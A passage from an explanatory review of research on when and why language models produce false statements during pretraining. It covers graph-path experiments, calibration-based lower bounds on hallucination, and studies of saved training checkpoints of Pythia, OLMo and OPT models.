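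Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the timing. The study by Wang, Dong and colleagues comes closest, but it compared finished models rather than following them through training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results, and the biography experiment is one of its tasks. Its marking scheme requires a graph in which recall and overconfidence emerge together during pretraining. The scheme describes what a successful replication would look like, but it isn't evidence that anyone has achieved one.

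### Errors that start at other times

Other kinds of error appear at different points in training. For *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each node represents an entity, such as a person, and each link represents a relation between two entities. If John is linked to Kim and Kim to Scott, the correct path from John to Scott goes through Kim.

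In one experiment, the prompt listed some of the links in a 10-node graph, and the model had to find a path using only those links. The researchers obtained 225,808 smaller graphs from the full one, giving nearly 4 million training examples. They measured how often the model's path existed in the full graph, and how often it also used only the links listed in the prompt.

With 20% of the training examples, the model learned the full graph first and learned to follow the prompt later. Early in training, it often gave paths that existed in the full graph but used links missing from the prompt, an error the researchers call path reuse. With only 0.1% of the examples, the gap between the two measures persisted, even though the training and validation losses kept falling.

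Another experiment tested memory alone. The researchers trained six-layer models on paths through graphs of 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with many internal links and few links between them. The prompt gave only the start and end of a path. A path counted as correct if every link in it existed. The table shows average accuracy over three random seeds.

| Communities | Chance of a link within / between communities | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
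|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

Accuracy rose and then fell, with the largest drops in graphs with many communities. In the graph whose errors the researchers examined most closely, the most common mistake was to jump to a node three links away, and its share of the errors grew during training. They call this mistake path compression. The skipped nodes tended to have few outgoing links, and many were bridges between communities.

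Dai and colleagues suggest that the model treats nodes that often appear in the same path as directly linked. In their simplified version, the model's prediction is a weighted mixture of one-step and two-step moves, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose John leads to Scott only through Kim, and Kim has two outgoing links. The false shortcut from John to Scott becomes more likely than the true link from John to Kim if λ₂ is more than twice λ₁. If four people like Kim connect John to Scott, λ₂ only has to be more than half of λ₁, because the probabilities of the two-step routes add up.

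They found a similar pattern in text. They turned paths through a graph of 500 invented people into stories of about 80 words and trained models with 6 to 24 layers on them. The models skipped the fewest people early in training and always skipped more than that after the loss had converged. A four-layer model trained on DocRED, a set of real documents with a hand-built list of relations, also preserved paths better before it began to overfit.

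"Hallucination" means different things in the two studies. Path reuse is a faithfulness error, because the model fails to follow the prompt, but the link it states may well be true in the full graph. It is therefore weak evidence of when a model starts making false statements about the world. Path compression does produce such statements, but they concern known entities and the relations between them. We also cannot tell whether these errors were overconfident, because the accuracy figures don't measure the model's confidence.

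The graph results are therefore compatible with the biography results. Overconfident errors about unknown people can begin when recall does, while false shortcuts between known people become more common much later. The later decline may depend on repetition, since the graph models trained on the same paths in every epoch and the biography model almost never trained on the same biography twice.

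## Why training on true text still produces false statements

The biography models were trained only on sentences that were true in their invented world, yet they learned to produce false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that error-free training text cannot prevent false statements about certain kinds of fact.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about what a woman called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. People write many such posts, so a model that predicts text well must treat them as likely. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because no rule determines who ate what. They call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model could learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

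*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to cover both questions and answers such as "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The paper's theory first links generating statements to the simpler problem of classifying them, then applies that link to arbitrary facts.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible statements of some kind into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. They then define the is-it-valid problem, which is to label each statement in a test set as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*.

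A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. The researchers count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement sampled from the model is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model labels wrongly. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

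The proof treats the accepted and rejected statements separately:

1. **Accepted errors.** Each error has a probability of 1/(2|*E*|) of being the next test statement. If the model accepts it, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
2. **Rejected valid statements.** Let *b* be the share of the training distribution that the model rejects. Half of the test comes from that distribution, so these mistakes add *b*/2 to the misclassification rate.
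3. **What the model generates below the threshold.** By the definition of δ, the model generates rejected statements with a total probability of at least *b* − δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this can belong to valid statements, because there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest belongs to errors.
4. **Adding up.** The errors above and below the threshold together give the bound.

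Suppose we ask about the birthplaces of 1,000 people who never appeared in the training text, each born in one of 800 cities. There are 1,000 true statements and 799,000 false ones. A model that ignores names gives each statement a probability of 1/800,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/799,000, so the model rejects every statement, which makes δ zero. Half of the test consists of true statements, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The bound on the error rate is then 1 − 1/799, or 99.87%, and the actual error rate is 799/800, or 99.88%.

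The same proof works when the model answers questions. The term |*V*|/|*E*| then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply the bound, we need to know how often a model will face a question that its training text never answered. We can estimate this from the training text with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

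If a text contains *N* statements about birthdays, the missing mass is the chance that the next statement would be about someone new. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate, the share of the *N* statements whose fact appears exactly once. This estimate makes sense because a statement removed at random can stand in for the next one, and it is new to the remaining text exactly when its fact appeared only once.

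Kalai and colleagues then assume that the facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely ones, independently of all other questions. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know", and both count as valid. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

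where |*E*c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The main step of the proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer the text never gave, so we can imagine choosing the missing answers after training. Suppose the trained model accepts *k* of the 365 possible birthdays for someone missing from the text. If we pick the true birthday at random, the model rejects it with probability (365 − *k*)/365 and accepts a randomly chosen wrong date with probability *k*/365. These probabilities add up to 1 and each applies to half of the test, so the misclassification rate for people missing from the text is 1/2, whatever *k* is. Doubling this rate and multiplying by the missing mass gives the missing mass itself, which is approximately the singleton rate.

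In the theorem, the singletons only indicate how many unseen facts to expect. The theorem doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong. A model may memorise every fact it has seen once and make all of its errors on facts it has never seen.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. They write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The table gives the exact bounds for a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration (δ = 0). The last column comes from a second part of the theorem, which describes a calibrated training method whose error rate almost matches the lower bound.

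| Birthday statements in the training text | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum error rate for the method in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The minimum approaches 19.5% as the sample grows but never exceeds it, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large samples. With 100,000 statements, the formula gives a negative number and therefore no useful minimum.

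The 20% must also be a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 20% of people appear once and the other 80% appear eight times each. Only about 3% of the statements are singletons, so the bound is correspondingly lower. The theorem weights the error rate the same way, since it assumes users ask about people in proportion to how often the text discusses them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, we should expect more errors.

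The method in the proof also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem of false statements. The method memorises every answer it has seen. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response occurs for that person in the training distribution, and otherwise picks a date at random. If the text gives a birthday 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, a calibrated model does the same for people whose birthdays it has not seen, and nearly all of the dates it gives for them are wrong.

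### Why training pushes towards calibration

The bounds are only useful if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason why minimising cross-entropy should make it small. They multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the loss as a function of *s* has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

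For example, suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.9 to the statements it accepts, but these make up only 60% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.3. Setting *s* to 1/6 would reduce the total to 0.6 and lower the average loss by 0.31 nats per statement. Training should produce roughly this adjustment in any model flexible enough to make it.

This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, and it applies to whole statements rather than tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated for individual words but mostly produce gibberish. Hallucination became a problem only when models could write plausible sentences.

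Developers could estimate δ for a real model by comparing how often training statements exceed the threshold with how often the model's own samples do. Indirect support comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

### Errors from a poor fit

A model can also make errors about facts that appear many times in its training text if it is the wrong kind of model for them. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that, for questions with one correct answer among *C* choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that kind could achieve.

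In their example, a trigram model has to finish two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it cannot tell them apart. Its best possible misclassification rate is 1/2, and with two choices this means that at least half of its answers are wrong, however much text it is trained on.

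A more recent case is counting letters. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model reads the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

Invented book and article references may belong here too. A published work is usually listed in many places, such as its author's website, catalogues and other reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores them less reliably than a database. When the singleton rate is low, the singleton bound gives a minimum error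 rate close to zero, which is compatible with both explanations and with any actual error rate. The bound therefore can't explain these errors, and frequent mistakes about well-documented facts would not be evidence for it.

Kalai and colleagues list three further causes: problems that take too much computation to solve, such as decrypting a message without the key; questions unlike anything in the training text; and falsehoods that the model copies from that text.

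### Spread-out guesses and overconfident errors

The singleton bound does not explain the overconfident errors in the biography experiment. If people appear at random, an average of λ times each, the singleton rate is about *e*^−λ. In that experiment the rate was about 37% after 500 steps and 0.03% after 4,000. By the end, when each person had appeared 32 times on average, almost certainly no singletons were left. The theorem is then consistent with a model that makes no errors about the people in the training population. It doesn't cover the held-out people, because they were not in that population.

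The more general is-it-valid bound still applies to them, because it holds for any distribution of true statements. The table compares two models on the 1,000 people missing from the training text, the one that ignores names and one that gives a probability of 0.9 to a single, arbitrary city for each person.

| | Even spread over 800 cities | 0.9 on one city per person |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 50% | 50% |
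| Miscalibration (δ) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Minimum error rate from the bound | 99.9% | 10% |
| Expected error rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Both models are almost always wrong, but the bound accounts for nearly all of the first model's errors and only a small part of the second's. The bound shows that a calibrated model that has to name a city will usually name the wrong one, but it does not explain why a model would put most of its probability on one city. Doing so is a failure of calibration, which makes the bound weaker.

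The theory and the experiment therefore describe different causes. The theory explains why a model spreads its guesses across many answers when its training text lacks the right one. The overconfident errors in the experiment probably came from a lookup that returned a result even for names it had never stored. A model can have both problems, since good calibration on average can hide overconfidence about people who were not in its training text.

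Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This looks more like guessing among many dates than overconfidence in one wrong date, but three samples are too few to be sure.

The singleton rate may also affect how overconfident a model becomes, because the loss penalises confident guesses about someone new. Assigning a probability of 0.9 to one arbitrary city adds an average of 2.29 nats to the loss on such a statement. If 20% of statements concern someone new, this raises the average loss across all statements by 0.46 nats. At step 4,000 of the biography experiment, only about 0.03% of statements concerned someone new, so the increase is less than 0.001 nats.

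Web text contains many facts that appear only once, so pretraining on it may discourage overconfidence much more strongly than the biography experiment did. However, Zucchet and colleagues saw no significant change when they added new people gradually, and nobody seems to have tested the idea by directly varying the share of such facts.

### Tests of the singleton relation

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, and measured how often models produced false statements. They did not measure how confident the models were about unfamiliar names.

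Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the previous one alone. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each with six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. The hallucination rate rose with it, roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

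A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is compatible with the theory only if the models were also badly miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. But poor fit may explain part of the trend. A bigram model uses only the previous item to predict the next, so it can join the first half of one record to the second half of another. More distinct records create more opportunities for this error. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less, though the relation with the singleton rate stayed the same.

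They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

The bound also implies that a model can hallucinate less than the singleton rate only if it is miscalibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. They trained the smallest T5 model on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, normally for the first two-thirds of the run and then with 5% of the examples repeated ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving under normal training.

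The GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, responded differently. Repeating examples late in training increased their hallucination rate, and repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%. This is consistent with the theory, because a lower bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't require it to.

The benefit is also narrower than it looks, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models generated freely. A model that generates more biographies of a few well-learned people will produce fewer false ones without having learned any more about everyone else.

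Kalai and colleagues say that this work "largely corroborates" their theory. That is fair for the direction of the effect but not its size, since Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relation varied too much between models and datasets to check the formula itself. The test is also not fully independent. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for helpful discussions, and the published paper lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala. A test on a large model and natural text would be more convincing, but it would require counting how often each fact appears in the training data.

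### What the idealised setting leaves out

The theory assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that examples are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text and multiple wordings would, if anything, make real models hallucinate more. That is plausible, but other departures from the assumptions could make them hallucinate less. Kalai and Vempala mention that documents with several facts might reduce hallucination. So might regularities, such as a person who has the same lunch every day or a surname that hints at a birthplace.

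Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a deeper objection to Kalai and Vempala's original theory, which defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it isn't in Wikipedia.

Das and Srivastava also ask whether calibration is the cause of hallucination. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements that were not in its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if the missing mass is large enough. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that hallucinates must also be innovating, since all of its training data is true. A model therefore has to stop producing new statements to avoid hallucination, and becoming less calibrated is not enough.

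One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on training set size and show that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

Their result depends on an assumption they share with Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts about people's lunches and birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce a correct inequality that nobody has written down.

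### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers make the stronger claim that no language model can avoid hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves this for all computable models with a diagonal argument. It lists the models and the possible inputs in order, then defines the correct answer to the first input as something the first model does not output, the correct answer to the second input as something the second model does not output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input.

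*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens this by proving that there is one fixed set of acceptable answers for which every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data. Such errors may still be rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice.

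*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses these proofs together with gaps in training data and flaws in evaluation, and concludes that hallucination is "an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models".

Kalai and Vempala explicitly warned against reading their theorem as proof that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. They describe a system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it can answer only a narrow range of questions.

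The disagreement is largely about whether abstaining counts as an error. The proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* must treat abstaining as unacceptable for some inputs, because otherwise a model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, contradicting the proof. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but for a user who wants to avoid being misled, abstaining is a very different failure from inventing an answer.

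Another line of theory gives a more optimistic result for text that follows rules. In "language generation in the limit", an algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that this is possible with a finite number of errors for every countable collection of languages. They then study algorithms that never stop making errors but make them at a limited rate, and show that for some larger collections the permitted rate determines whether generation is possible. This doesn't conflict with the singleton bound, because an algorithm can learn a language's structure from examples but can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

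Abstention is also consistent with the singleton bound, but it makes the model miscalibrated. Suppose 20% of questions concern people missing from the training text, and the training distribution always gives a birthday. If the model says "I don't know" to all of those questions, the calibration error δ is 0.2. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of zero.

Pretraining penalises a model for answering "I don't know" when the training text gives an answer. When the text states the birthday of someone the model has not seen before, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9. If it puts 0.99 on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5. A model therefore has to learn in post-training to abstain more often than people do in its training text.

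## What saved checkpoints of large models show

In the biography experiments, overconfident errors about unknown people began at the same time as recall. To look for the same pattern in ordinary language models, researchers need checkpoints from pretraining on natural text. Most of these come from two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo includes Olmo 3, and its developers publish the training text as well as the weights.

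With a series of saved checkpoints, researchers can count how often a name has appeared in the training text by each point in training, or restart training from a checkpoint with altered text. But they can't choose what the original training text contained. No one deliberately excluded a group of people from it, and common facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency. The checkpoints are also often billions of tokens apart, which limits how precisely researchers can date a change.

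### Fluent text gains probability first

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied 18 to 36 checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at each of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A text has lower perplexity when the model gives it a higher probability.

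The researchers wanted to find texts to which small models give higher probabilities than large ones do. This was harder than they expected, because the larger models gave higher probabilities even to strings of random tokens. They therefore generated the texts by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each possible next token from the 125-million-parameter model's, and choosing only among tokens where the difference was positive. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes a husband and then discovers that the narrator is still asleep.

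During training, the perplexity of these texts fell in the smallest model and rose in the larger ones, although in the 1.3-billion-parameter model it fell before rising. Xia and colleagues infer that training at first makes such text more probable under every model, then makes it less probable under the larger ones.

The paper describes the texts as hallucinations but does not check them for factual accuracy, and many contain no factual claim to check. The result shows that models learn to write fluently before they learn to make sense. Similarly, a model trained on biographies learns to name cities before it learns which person comes from which city. The finding therefore fits the view that guesses spread across many possible answers appear early in training, but it has little bearing on overconfident errors.

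A more relevant measurement from the same study is the probability that models assigned to the right and wrong options in multiple-choice tasks. On 12 tasks where accuracy improves steadily with model size, both became more probable for most of training, and a gap between them opened only near the end. On six tasks where accuracy jumps at a certain size, the gap began to widen in the two largest models once their perplexity on ordinary held-out text dropped below 8.

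False statements therefore gained probability alongside true ones for much of pretraining. This doesn't imply that the models were overconfident, because a wrong option is usually a well-formed phrase of the right kind, and a model that learns what kind of phrase to expect will raise the probability of every option. Average perplexities can't show whether any wrong answer received more probability than the evidence warranted.

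### New facts fade unless they return

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, changed the training text of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Starting from three points in pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, they resumed training on the original data and mixed in passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

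The researchers tracked the log probability of the correct ending in 1,800 test sentences. Some repeated a training sentence, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine several sentences from a passage.

The log probability rose soon after each appearance of a passage and then fell. A model learned a fact only by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Models tended to forget more slowly when the passages were paraphrased. The gain from each appearance was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it was no larger late in pretraining than early.

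In the biography experiments, a model had to read about everyone several times before it recalled anything about individuals. The OLMo models had no such delay, which fits the attention-patching result. After 170 billion tokens, a model probably has a working recall circuit, so it can learn new facts without first having to form one. The exception was the earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, which learned much less steadily, perhaps because its circuit was still developing.

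Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact reappears too rarely, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They estimated when the gains would disappear by extending the fitted lines, and caution that the true threshold probably varies between kinds of facts.

If the threshold exists, a model could encounter a person's name many times in different contexts and never retain the birthplace. This would be a plausible source of false answers about people in the training data. But the experiment measured only the probability of the true answer. If that rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the remaining 0.99 may be spread over hundreds of wrong answers or be concentrated mostly on one.

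Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, studied forgetting without adding invented facts. They trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) for one to six passes. They saved 110 checkpoints per pass and labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities in the text. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity.

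The model learned common facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in ten or fewer passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Some of the extra forgetting is expected, because a model can forget only what it has learned. Still, frequency clearly isn't the only factor. For the more frequent facts, the model also did better when the text named both entities instead of calling one of them "he" or "the team".

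The LMEnt models correctly answered 66% of PopQA questions about entities that often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all the questions. The many answers that weren't correct could be used to study hallucination, but the analysis of learning and forgetting records only whether each answer was right. It therefore can't show whether a model that forgot a fact went back to scattered guesses or settled on a particular wrong answer.

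Gottesman and colleagues also tested indirectly how firmly the 1-billion-parameter model had learned its correct answers. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model repeated it. After 10,000 training steps, it did so in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how often the entities had appeared together in training. After about one pass through the data, it did so much less often for facts that appeared often in the training data. The model was also easier to mislead about facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training.

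### Do hallucinations rise and fall?

If models keep forgetting and relearning facts, their error rates might also fluctuate. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) tested 16 Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. They report that measures of hallucination rose and fell across these checkpoints. In question answering, the best scores came before the end of training, so a low training loss did not guarantee the fewest errors.

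How much this says about false statements depends on the measures, and each has a weakness:

- **Self-contradiction.** SelfCheckGPT scores how far several responses from the same model contradict one another. A model with a probability of 0.9 on Lagos would repeat "Lagos" and look reliable, while a model that spread its guesses over 800 cities would look terrible. The score therefore picks up spread-out guesses and misses overconfident errors.
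- **Exact match.** This is the share of answers that match the reference answer. It can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, and it treats all wrong answers alike.
- **Summary overlap.** This counts the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. It concerns a supplied document, and a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still be false.
- **Perplexity.** This measures how well the model predicts a text, whether or not the text is true.

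Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say they are measuring confabulation, which they define as different responses to the same or similar inputs. Self-contradiction is a reasonable measure of that, but a poor measure of factual knowledge. Model size made almost no difference to the self-contradiction score, whereas larger LMEnt models answered more questions about common facts.

Chance also causes some fluctuation. If a model always had a 20% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score would typically vary by about 2 percentage points from one test to the next. To show that the model itself is fluctuating, researchers would need to test each checkpoint repeatedly and find that scores differ more between checkpoints than between repeated tests of the same checkpoint.

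Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, so 20 evenly spaced checkpoints are more than 7,000 steps apart, which is too far to pinpoint when hallucination starts.

### Recall develops at different speeds

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model more closely, using the final model and 40 intermediate checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, apart. It tested the model on 160 facts. Most were about places, such as a country's capital, and the rest had a person's name as the answer, such as the director of a film.

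After about 100 billion training tokens, the model got the first token of the answer right for 80% of the place questions. It took nearly 300 billion to reach 80% on questions about people. By then, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely tokens, even when it did not come first. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model had already narrowed down the candidates and still had to rank them correctly.

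During that stage, the model often ranked a wrong name first. An overconfident error could occur then, but a ranking doesn't show how much probability the top name received. A model that gives ten names a probability of 0.1 each and a model that gives one wrong name 0.9 can both have the right name in the top ten.

The researchers also traced which attention heads, the separate attention units within each layer, contributed to the model's output. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Many changed roles during training, and those that contributed only to particular answers were the least stable. The last intermediate checkpoint and the final model shared only about 20% of the heads in that group, but more than two-thirds of training took place between those two points, so the low overlap does not mean that the heads changed quickly. The feed-forward parts of the model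 were more stable.

In the biography model, the attention needed for recall developed during the plateau, before most of the facts were stored. But the OLMo results suggest that on natural text, parts of the recall circuit keep changing long after the model can answer many questions. If so, recall in large models may not begin at a single moment, and overconfidence could begin at different times for different kinds of facts.

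### The date depends on the question

A checkpoint may also recall a fact when asked in one way but fail when asked in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. The study used 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 100 of them from the main part of pretraining, and also followed a 32-billion-parameter model.

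If a model can complete "The capital of France is" and has learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, it should be able to pick Paris from a list, provided both formats draw on the same stored fact. Elhelo and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,031 combinations of fact and format in the smaller model. In 47.9% of them, the model did not give the answer in the second format by the expected checkpoint. The figure for the larger model was 50.3%.

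These figures depend partly on what counts as having learned a format. The researchers counted a format as learned once the model answered 25% of the facts reliably, so a model could meet the threshold while it was still bad at multiple choice. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a half-learned format. But that would not explain why the mismatch between formats grew, rather than shrank, as training continued. By the end, the particular pairing of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the log probability of the right answer, beyond the general difficulty of each fact and each format.

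A study that uses one prompt format can show only when a model begins to answer questions in that format. A model that seems to start hallucinating about French cities at one checkpoint might have answered correctly if the questions had been worded differently. Elhelo and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers and did not analyse which wrong answers the model preferred.

Early checkpoints bring a separate difficulty, because the model may not yet be able to do the task in the prompt. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families including Pythia and two generations of OLMo. It tested about 20 checkpoints of each on 91 simple tasks, with worked examples in the prompt, and recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold.

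The models acquired skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words and extracting facts from a supplied passage, then logic, then simple world knowledge, such as a country's currency. The agreement held only for fixed thresholds and disappeared when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score.

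Since models learn to copy before they learn to recall facts, an early checkpoint might answer a question about Zhu's birthplace by repeating a city from one of the worked examples. The answer would be false and possibly very confident, but it wouldn't be evidence of what the model had stored about Zhu. Liu and colleagues scored only exact matches, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens. Researchers can reduce the risk with plain sentence completions, as in the biography experiments, because these don't require the model to recognise a question or imitate an example.

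### Wrong answers that follow a pattern

Most of these studies treat a wrong answer only as the absence of a right one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong answers models choose. It uses questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo-2's training text.

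The researchers first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with a small share of synthetic comparisons. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from how often each entity had appeared so far, which entity came first in the prompt, and the true values. They then removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

When synthetic comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the model at first favoured the more frequent entity. This preference peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The model then favoured the entity in a particular position, and after about 2,500 steps it began to choose by the true values. With a tenth as many comparisons, it never progressed beyond choosing by position, and with ten times as many, it skipped that stage. When Chan and colleagues made all the entities about equally common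 in the natural and synthetic text, the early preference for frequent names almost disappeared, which is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause it.

They then tested OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which had been trained without the synthetic comparisons. They tested each model at 26 checkpoints on nine kinds of comparison. The stages came in the same order, but not every stage appeared for every task and model size. All three appeared in the largest model.

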